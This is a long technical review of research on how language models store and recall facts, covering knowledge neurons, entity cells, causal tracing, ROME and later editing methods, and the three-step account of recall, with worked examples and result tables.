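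In the fully trained MultiBERT, after 2 million training steps, the probability of the target word most often fell by 50–75% while the probabilities of other words barely changed, which looks like a replication of Dai and colleagues' result. But the pattern was almost the same after 20,000 steps, 1% of the way through training, and at every later stage that Ariyama reports. The pattern also held when Ariyama replaced the neurons' values with those from an unrelated sentence about a key, instead of setting them to zero.

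Zeroing the neurons had selective effects in the three Pythia models (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) early in training but not at the end. In the smallest model, the effects appeared at step 0, when the weights were still random. By the end of its training, zeroing the neurons also lowered the probability of other words.

A model with random weights has no knowledge, so a test it can pass does not measure knowledge. Such a model probably passes the suppression test because the test largely repeats the selection of the neurons, which would tend to produce a fall in any network, trained or not. Ariyama's experiment supplies a control that Dai and colleagues' suppression test lacked.

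Measuring relative changes makes the problem worse. If an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each token gets 0.002%. If the correct token's probability then falls to 0.001%, that counts as a 50% reduction, although the model had almost no chance of giving the right answer in the first place.

On their own, the results for MultiBERTs are weaker evidence against the idea that these neurons store facts, because after 20,000 steps a model has already read a lot of text and may well have learned that kittens become cats. The search also found hundreds of neurons per word in the untrained MultiBERT but only about a dozen later in training. Ariyama suggests that training may concentrate the response to a word in fewer neurons.

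These neurons did not pass the search consistently during training, however. For "japan", neuron 288 in layer 10 passed at 300,000 steps, then stopped passing, and passed again from 1 million steps onwards. Two other neurons passed only at the final stage. A model could in principle move a fact from one neuron to another as it trains, but an unstable search would give the same result.

Ariyama also tested whether the score tends to be higher for neurons near the output. In the original BERT, the search found more neurons in the higher layers, but their average score did not consistently increase towards the output. This is some evidence against such a bias, though the average excludes neurons that missed the cut-off.

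Ariyama remarks that "word neurons" would be a more accurate name, because the method uses only the probability of a word. A better definition of a knowledge neuron would require its effect to grow as the model learns to answer correctly.

### Neurons that recur across facts

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives a specific account of what knowledge neurons do if they don't store facts. Balogh identified 27 neurons, out of 3,072 in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, that seem to respond to how predictable the text is instead of its subject matter. Some push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and", and others suppress unsuitable candidates. Balogh calls them routing neurons because they adjust a prediction that earlier parts of the model have assembled.

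Balogh then applied knowledge attribution to this layer on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison overstates the overlap, because routing neurons affect almost every prediction, so any measure of influence will tend to pick them. The repetition across prompts is better evidence. Eight routing neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, though the answers were as varied as Paris, Jupiter and Au, the symbol for gold. A neuron that stored one of these facts should not be among the top neurons for nearly all the others.

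When Balogh set the top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Dai and colleagues found the opposite in BERT. Balogh argues that attention heads had already brought the answer into the residual stream, and that the neurons were pushing the model towards words like "the" instead. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which can redirect traffic when changed but don't contain the destinations. Similarly, a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

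The rise in probability is surprising, though, because zeroing only one neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability of the right answer. Balogh may have ranked the neurons by the size of their influence, whether positive or negative, or the neurons may have a different effect together than separately. The procedure also lacked Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter and their rule against editing neurons that many facts share. That rule would probably have excluded neurons that recur in 16 out of 20 prompts.

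In another experiment, Balogh tested whether the layer could supply answers on its own by adding up the contributions of the neurons outside the routing group on 160 factual prompts and checking which tokens they promoted most. The right answer was among the top ten tokens for only 18 prompts. These included completions of highly predictable phrases, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", but none of the 15 capitals. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France.

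These results come from the last layer of a model with 124 million parameters. The model may have retrieved the fact in an earlier layer, leaving the last layer to do little more than adjust the prediction. Balogh accepts this possibility and found no comparable group of routing neurons in the other 11 layers. Balogh leaves open whether the knowledge neurons in BERT also do routing. The experiment gives strong reason for caution about attribution scores in the last layer, but little evidence about neurons in the middle of a model or in larger models.

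### Neurons tied to answers

If the trouble lies in the attribution score, a different search might do better. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, score each neuron by how much it adds directly to the logit of the answer:

contribution = m × (v · u)

Here m is the neuron's value at the last position, v is its row of output weights, and u is the model's output vector for the answer token. If m is 2 and v · u is 0.5, the neuron adds 1 to the logit. Pan and colleagues select about 20 neurons per fact, leaving out the last few layers because changes there damage the model's writing. They then train a small adjustment to those neurons' output weights until the model gives a new answer. In Llama 2 7B, this changes about 97,000 parameters, compared with 45 million for a rank-one edit.

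The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B as percentages. The last column shows how often the model's answers to other questions about the same subject did not change.

| Edit | Gives the new answer | Gives it when the subject has another name | Keeps other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Dai and colleagues' edit | 17.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Rank-one edit | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
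| Neuron edit, selected neurons | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Neuron edit, random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

Dai and colleagues' edit did worse than no edit, which agrees with the low success rates that Niu and colleagues cite. But the new method did much better, so the weakness is in Dai and colleagues' way of finding and editing neurons, not in neuron-level editing in general. The selected neurons also carried the new answer over to other names for the subject in nearly 90% of cases, which would be surprising if they responded only to particular combinations of tokens.

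The last row complicates this defence, because edits to random neurons succeeded every time in Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the time in Llama 2 7B and 85.6% of the time in GPT-J. With enough adjustment, almost any group of neurons can produce a new answer, so success alone is poor evidence that the edited neurons stored the old one. The selected neurons outperformed random ones most clearly when the subject was called by another name, by 11 percentage points in Llama 3 8B, 16 in Llama 2 7B and 30 in GPT-J. This is the study's best evidence that the selected neurons have some special connection with the fact.

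That connection may be only with the answer. For example, for the fact that the actor Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the output weights of the top neuron promoted "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai" in GPT-J, and "India" and "Indian" in Llama 2 7B. These look like neurons for India in general, which the model could use for any Indian citizen.

If so, editing them might change the citizenship the model gives for many other people, but the evaluation could hardly have detected this. Its tests for unwanted changes almost always used a different question about the same subject; in the dataset behind the table, only 0.9% were about a different subject. Dai and colleagues' test on unrelated facts could hardly have detected such changes either.

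### Neurons tied to subjects

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, started from the subject of a fact instead of the answer. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt asks about it. The name echoes the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

Dai and colleagues had kept the fact the same and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues kept the subject the same and varied the question, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's value at the last token of the name and expressed it relative to the neuron's usual range on 399 general prompts. Then they ranked the neurons by stability:

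stability = (average value)² ÷ standard deviation

A neuron with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, but with a standard deviation of 5 it scores 20. The top neuron therefore responds strongly to the name, and by about the same amount each time.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 well-known entities in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. For Dublin, it was neuron 3121 in layer 4. BERT's knowledge neurons were mostly near the output, so the two searches probably find different kinds of neuron.

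Yona and colleagues first tested the neurons by multiplying their values by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's value by −3 lowered the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 on a normalised scale, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a similarly selective effect. However, a negative factor reverses a neuron's contribution to the residual stream rather than just removing it, so some of the loss in recall may come from disrupting later layers.

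Their other test avoids this problem because it adds information instead of removing it. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. Then they activated a single neuron. The test covered 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. Activating the missing entity's neuron produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron or the average vector alone. Activating five neurons instead of one made almost no difference.

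This is stronger evidence that single neurons matter than anything in the original study. One neuron can stand in for a name, and its effect is specific to one entity. The search also found the same top neuron for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", for different ways of writing "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. These results are hard to explain by which tokens occur together.

There are still reasons for caution. Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, from a range of 1 to 200, which they note may make the results look too good. Some of the neurons also seem to respond to a word rather than an entity. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, probably because the researchers measured at the last token of each name. The effects carried over well to a version of the same model trained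 to follow instructions, but they were weaker and less consistent in models from other families, including Llama and Mistral.

Even where the evidence is strongest, an entity cell does not store a fact. The neuron for Obama affects answers to questions about his wife, his birthplace and his party. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to information stored elsewhere in the model. These neurons seem to be tied to the subject of a fact, and Pan and colleagues' neurons to the answer. A fact is the connection between the two, and neither study found a single neuron that stores that connection.

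### Storage in whole layers

The connection could still be in the feed-forward layers, spread across many neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats the research on locating and editing facts as strong evidence that these layers store facts, a weaker claim than that each fact is stored in a few neurons. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), the number of facts that trained feed-forward layers can hold grows with their size about as fast as theory allows. A single neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so reserving one or more neurons for every fact would use parameters very inefficiently. To store facts at anywhere near the optimal rate, a model has to use the same neurons for many facts.

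One fact may also depend on several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually had to process a subject in more than one layer before they could answer correctly, and that these layers were often not adjacent. A search for the few neurons that store Ireland's capital may therefore find neurons that contribute to the answer but don't store the whole fact.

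## Does a successful edit show where a fact is stored?

Many claims about where models store facts are based on editing. Researchers change one part of a model, and if the model then gives a different answer, they conclude that this part stored the old one. Dai and colleagues applied this reasoning to single neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to whole feed-forward layers. They traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and then replaced facts by changing the weights of one such layer. Their edits worked far better than Dai and colleagues', but later experiments showed that edits work almost as well in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

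### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses the same three runs as other activation patching, with noise hiding the subject in the corrupted one. One of Meng and colleagues' prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The runs are:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual-stream vector at every token and layer.
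2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they use the corrupted prompt again but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

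The effect of restoring that vector is

effect = P(Seattle in run 3) − P(Seattle in run 2)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after restoration. The effect is 0.40, half of the 0.80 lost to the noise. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer maps where the information matters.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

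A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so its effect doesn't show which component supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of feed-forward layers and attention separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored a vector but kept that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted caused no such change. This suggests that information about the subject has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can affect the model's answer.

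From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers receive a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

Causal tracing is less precise for individual facts than these averages suggest. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three wordings, and the peak was in layer 16, 12 or 20. For the Space Needle, the peak was in layer 18 for one wording and layer 14 for two others. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing identifies a broad region rather than a particular layer. Zhang and Nanda found that the size of the peak also depends on whether noise is used.

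### Rank-one model editing

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which writes a new fact into one feed-forward layer. ROME treats the layer's output matrix, W, as a memory that links keys to values. Geva and colleagues had assigned a key and a value to each neuron, but in ROME a key, k, is the list of all the neurons' activations in the layer, and its value is the layer's whole output, Wk.

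Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The first step is to find the key for the subject. ROME puts short random texts, xⱼ, before "Space Needle", records the neurons' values at the subject's last token, and takes the average:

k\* = (1/N) × [k(x₁ + subject) + … + k(x_N + subject)]

The second step is to find a value for the new fact. ROME searches for an output vector, z, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token:

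v\* = the z that minimises [−log P(Paris) + drift]

The drift term measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a". It discourages values of z that make the model treat the Space Needle as a different kind of thing.

The third step changes the weights so that the key produces the new value:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The matrix C summarises how the neurons' values vary together on Wikipedia text. If the layer receives k\*, the last part of the formula equals 1, so the output is exactly v\*. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the change to W is a rank-one matrix because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector.

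The formula also determines how far the edit spreads. For any other key, k, the output moves in the same direction by a fraction of the full change:

fraction = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

In a layer with two neurons that vary independently and equally, C cancels out. If k\* is (1, 2), the key (2, −1) has no overlap with k\*, so its output stays the same. The output for the key (1, 1) changes by 3/5 as much as the output for k\*.

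Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". These are their results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Edit | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in other wordings | Keeps the old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Dai and colleagues' edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
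| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning changed the intended fact but also damaged many others, while ROME largely avoided such damage. After the ROME edit about Pierre Curie, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

Meng and colleagues' best evidence about where facts are stored came from editing at different layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over best to other wordings around layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. On average, tracing and editing pointed to the same region.

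However, ROME doesn't need to find the old fact to replace it. It searches for any layer output v\* that produces "Paris", and the search can succeed wherever the layer's output has enough influence on the answer. *But is it really in Rome*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warned that readers could infer too much from the edits.

### Successful edits in the "wrong" layers

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit to layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places in layer 6 than for facts it places in layer 18.

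They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.80, the score is 0.75. For each layer, they also calculated the share of the lost probability that causal tracing recovered. They restored five adjacent feed-forward layers at a time and took the highest result across tokens.

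For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and similar methods usually edit GPT-J. It peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

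Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

The first of those figures probably exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters. Because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, much of the variation may be between that layer and the others, which would leave little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when there was more variation. Across all the editing methods and goals tested, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The conclusion was the same with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, other measures of success and a different localisation method.

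Perhaps knowing where a fact is matters less for inserting a new answer than for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues tested this with four variants of the task. For a university in Madrid, the edits would have these goals:

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model say the university is in Sweden |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
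| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

Tracing was also of almost no use for fact erasure, even though erasing a fact seems to require finding it first. The clearest positive relationship was in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3 points of additional variation. Fact forcing is the task most similar to causal tracing, because both try to recover the right answer from a noisy subject. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

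### Overriding a fact without changing its store

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit to layer 6 then adds 9 to the logit of "Paris". The model may now answer "Paris", although the weights in layer 17 have not changed and still raise the logit of "Seattle".

A successful edit shows that a component can control an answer, but not that it supplied the answer before the edit. To establish that, researchers would have to show at least that the same edit fails elsewhere, but Hase and colleagues found that it usually succeeds. Pan and colleagues also made successful edits to random neurons.

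Hase and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle layers, citing a finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite a conflicting finding that swapping layers does great damage. This makes it surprising that a fact could enter the residual stream at so many different points, and they leave that puzzle open.

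Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way in which an edit could work without changing the stored fact. They studied patching along a single direction in a layer's activations, instead of replacing all of them. Imagine a layer with two values. The first differs between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second could make the model say "Paris", but it is normally zero for both prompts. The activations might be:

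- Eiffel Tower: (2, 0)
- Colosseum: (0, 0)

If researchers patch from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the second prompt's values become (1, 1). The second value was zero in both original runs. The model may now answer "Paris" through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, which played no part in its normal answer.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. Like such a patch, a ROME edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. Not all ROME edits necessarily work this way. The researchers also found a direction in GPT-2 small that carried the information they were looking for, but they needed evidence about the rest of the circuit to confirm it.

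An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that a model can process an inserted fact differently from one it learned in training. They converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into token rankings after each layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its usual location, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

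Causal tracing is still useful, and it helped Meng and colleagues identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where a model's internal vectors contain information about a fact, which is a separate question from where editing can change the answer.

### Symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues tested whether a ROME edit affects a model's knowledge by using one to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

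After an edit that changed "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for the synonyms "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, models edited with ROME gave the new answer to the original prompt more than 96% of the time, but did much worse on the symmetry and synonym tests. One of these tests changed a person's field of work, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model also called the person a linguist.

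Edited models also often fail to draw inferences from the new fact. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which one edit changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for tests that simply reworded the edited fact.

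Niu and colleagues see these results as support for their view that feed-forward layers don't store knowledge. The formula offers an explanation for the synonym results. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" may produce quite different keys, so an edit for one may hardly affect the other. But ROME doesn't always fail this way. In Pan and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, most rank-one edits carried over to another name for the subject.

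The symmetry test is harder to interpret. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits work in one direction, and they argued that models store "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from its reverse. If so, an edit that changes only one direction could still have reached the right store, and the test would show only that the model's knowledge is fragmented. Asking what Rome is the capital of is also a weak test, because the edit did not rule out Rome still being Italy's capital. The unchanged answer about Ottawa is a clearer failure.

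Hase and colleagues conclude from these failures that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help researchers change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree that causal tracing has problems, but they object to this conclusion. They argue that ROME fails because it relies on an incomplete account of the mechanism. It edits only feed-forward weights, even though Meng and colleagues' own account gives attention an essential role. Niu and colleagues expect an analysis of the whole circuit to lead to better edits. Hase and colleagues also think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

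### Whether better localisation now gives better edits

Recent work suggests that choosing the right place does improve edits, but that the best place to edit need not be where the model stores the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact, using a corrected version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best overall, which they call the golden layer. The table shows the average accuracy of the edits on two datasets:

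| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Golden layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 1.000 | 0.987 | – |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma 3 12B, WikiBio | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

The first column shows the highest accuracy this method could reach if the best layer for each fact were known. On CounterFact, knowing it would improve accuracy by only 0.013. On WikiBio the possible gain is larger, but switching from tracing to the golden layer achieves most of it. Datta and colleagues also developed a faster way to find golden layers, based on gradients for the old and new answers. It produced better edits than tracing did, but it predicts where an edit will work rather than finding where the old fact is stored.

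Some new editing methods still use causal tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to general rules, which a model can express as a formula, a description or a specific instance. In three models, the effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions and in middle layers for instances, so the method edits different groups of layers for different forms. This could help with the consistency problems that Niu and colleagues found, but the tracing results alone can't show that the model stores the forms separately.

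Other methods look for a circuit instead of a layer. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few units, called features, active at a time. The method estimates how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer, and removes the weaker connections. It then selects features active at the subject's last token and adjusts their output until the model gives the new answer.

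The advantage is clearest when edits accumulate. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 successive edits from CounterFact, in percent:

| Method | Changes the model's weights? | Gives the new answer | Gives it in other wordings | Preserves other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (edits several layers) | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit (limits interference) | Yes | 97.7 | 39.6 | 45.9 |
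| GRACE (keeps edits in a separate store) | No | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.8 |
| SCAN | No | 100.0 | 86.7 | 95.1 |

SCAN also preserved the models' general abilities after 3,000 edits, while models edited with MEMIT fell towards zero accuracy on general tests after 2,000. However, some of this stability comes from leaving the original weights unchanged. SCAN saves the edits separately and adds a correction to the residual stream when a prompt activates enough of the same features. The old fact can stay in the model, and the correction overrides it.

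Localisation does help SCAN decide when to apply a correction. In Qwen3 8B, Liu and colleagues compared the features active on the original prompt with those active on a reworded one. The overlap was high enough to recognise the fact in 99.2% of cases when they used only features at the subject's last token, but in only 42.1% when they used every feature in the circuit, because many of the circuit's features are specific to the wording or to the type of answer.

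The most direct evidence that a successful edit can leave the old answer intact comes from models that accept images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, found that some edits made with a picture and a question failed when they asked the question in text alone. In InstructBLIP, the 50 neurons that contributed most to answers from text had an overlap score of only 0.018 with the top 50 for answers from images. In Qwen-VL, the score was around 0.3.

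Their method, DECODE, finds the two groups and edits them separately. In InstructBLIP, it gave the new answer 91.7% of the time with an image and 96.3% with text alone, compared with 86.5% and 68.3% for Pan and colleagues' neuron edit. In LLaVA, a third model, DECODE was better with text alone but worse with images. Editing the groups separately also worked better overall than editing their combined set, which suggests that localisation contributes to the improvement. But DECODE also trains on text-only questions, which could account for part of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't search for neurons, gave the new answer in InstructBLIP at least 98% of the time with or without an image. However, it changed the model's answers to unrelated questions more than DECODE did.

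## How does a model recall a fact, from the prompt to the answer?

Editing experiments show which parts of a model can change an answer. To find out how the model produces the answer, researchers have traced information from the prompt through the layers to the prediction. In their account, feed-forward layers and attention heads at several token positions all contribute to recalling the fact, which leaves a much smaller role for any single neuron.

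### Three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. A typical prompt of this kind is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". They propose that recall has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
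2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in higher layers use that information to extract "Apple" from the subject's last token.

The order of the last two steps comes from an experiment called attention knockout. Only attention can move information between positions, so the experiment stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier tokens, over five or nine adjacent layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers. The effect of the other tokens came earlier whether the subject or the relation was first in the prompt. The experiment blocked several layers at once because the method can miss information that reached another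 position before the block began.

For the first step, the researchers converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of tokens and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share that appeared rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When they set the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers to zero at that token, the share fell by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention layers lowered the share by less than 30%.

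This is good evidence that feed-forward layers supply most of the words related to the subject, but these words do not necessarily reflect facts about it. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To study the third step, the researchers examined what each layer added at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer promoted the model's final answer above all other tokens for 68.2% of prompts. For feed-forward layers, the figure was 31.3%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' figure to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent word from it.

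Some heads seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The analysis is approximate because it used the tokens' starting vectors instead of the enriched ones that the heads receive. But attention heads can store facts in principle. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that a one-layer model with no feed-forward layers can recall facts, using one head for the subject and another for the relation.

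### The same steps in newer models

Some newer models do not exactly follow these three steps, which have become the standard account of recall. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the causal tracing experiments on a wider range of models. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B fitted the standard account, with large effects in the early feed-forward layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, the largest effects were in the early attention layers.

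Choe and colleagues' evidence for Qwen is mixed, however. When they kept those attention layers at their corrupted values, restoring the subject's vector had almost the same effect as before, which suggests that the layers were not essential. They concluded that this test had not suppressed attention enough. They then set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero, and the results again suggested that attention matters.

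Hochman and colleagues examined the first step more closely by freezing the subject's vector after a given layer, so that later layers could not change it. On average, the model could still answer when they froze the vector after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, or layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The subject's vector is therefore usually ready well before the middle of the model.

But that finished vector is often not enough. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished vector but replaced all the earlier vectors with those of a different subject. Llama then failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases, later positions apparently have to use the subject's vectors from more than one layer.

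For about 80% of facts in each model, the researchers also found a second set of layers that could do the same job, usually deeper in the network. They don't know whether the model uses these alternatives when it runs without intervention. Their findings may explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, because an edit could succeed at any stage the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

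Newer evidence also supports the second step. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the answer. With five possible relations and five training examples of each, a simple classifier was right 91% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65% when it used only what the heads brought from the subject's last token, so much of the information about the relation must come from other tokens. The classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

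### Adding up weak signals

In the three-step account, the model uses the relation to pick out one attribute of the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found a simpler mechanism behind much of this selection. Several components each promote a different set of candidate answers, and the right answer scores highest because it belongs to more than one set.

They mainly studied Pythia 2.8B, with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because a head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, they could calculate how much of its effect on each logit came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's. They then sorted the heads into three groups:

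- Subject heads get over ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads draw on both.

Feed-forward layers at the last position behave like relation heads, promoting many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

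This invented example shows how two contributions can settle the answer when neither could do so alone. The numbers are additions to the logits:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads and feed-forward layers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The subject heads alone would tie "Italy" with "Rome", and the other components alone would tie it with "Spain". Adding their contributions makes "Italy" 20 times as likely as either "Rome" or "Spain" after the softmax.

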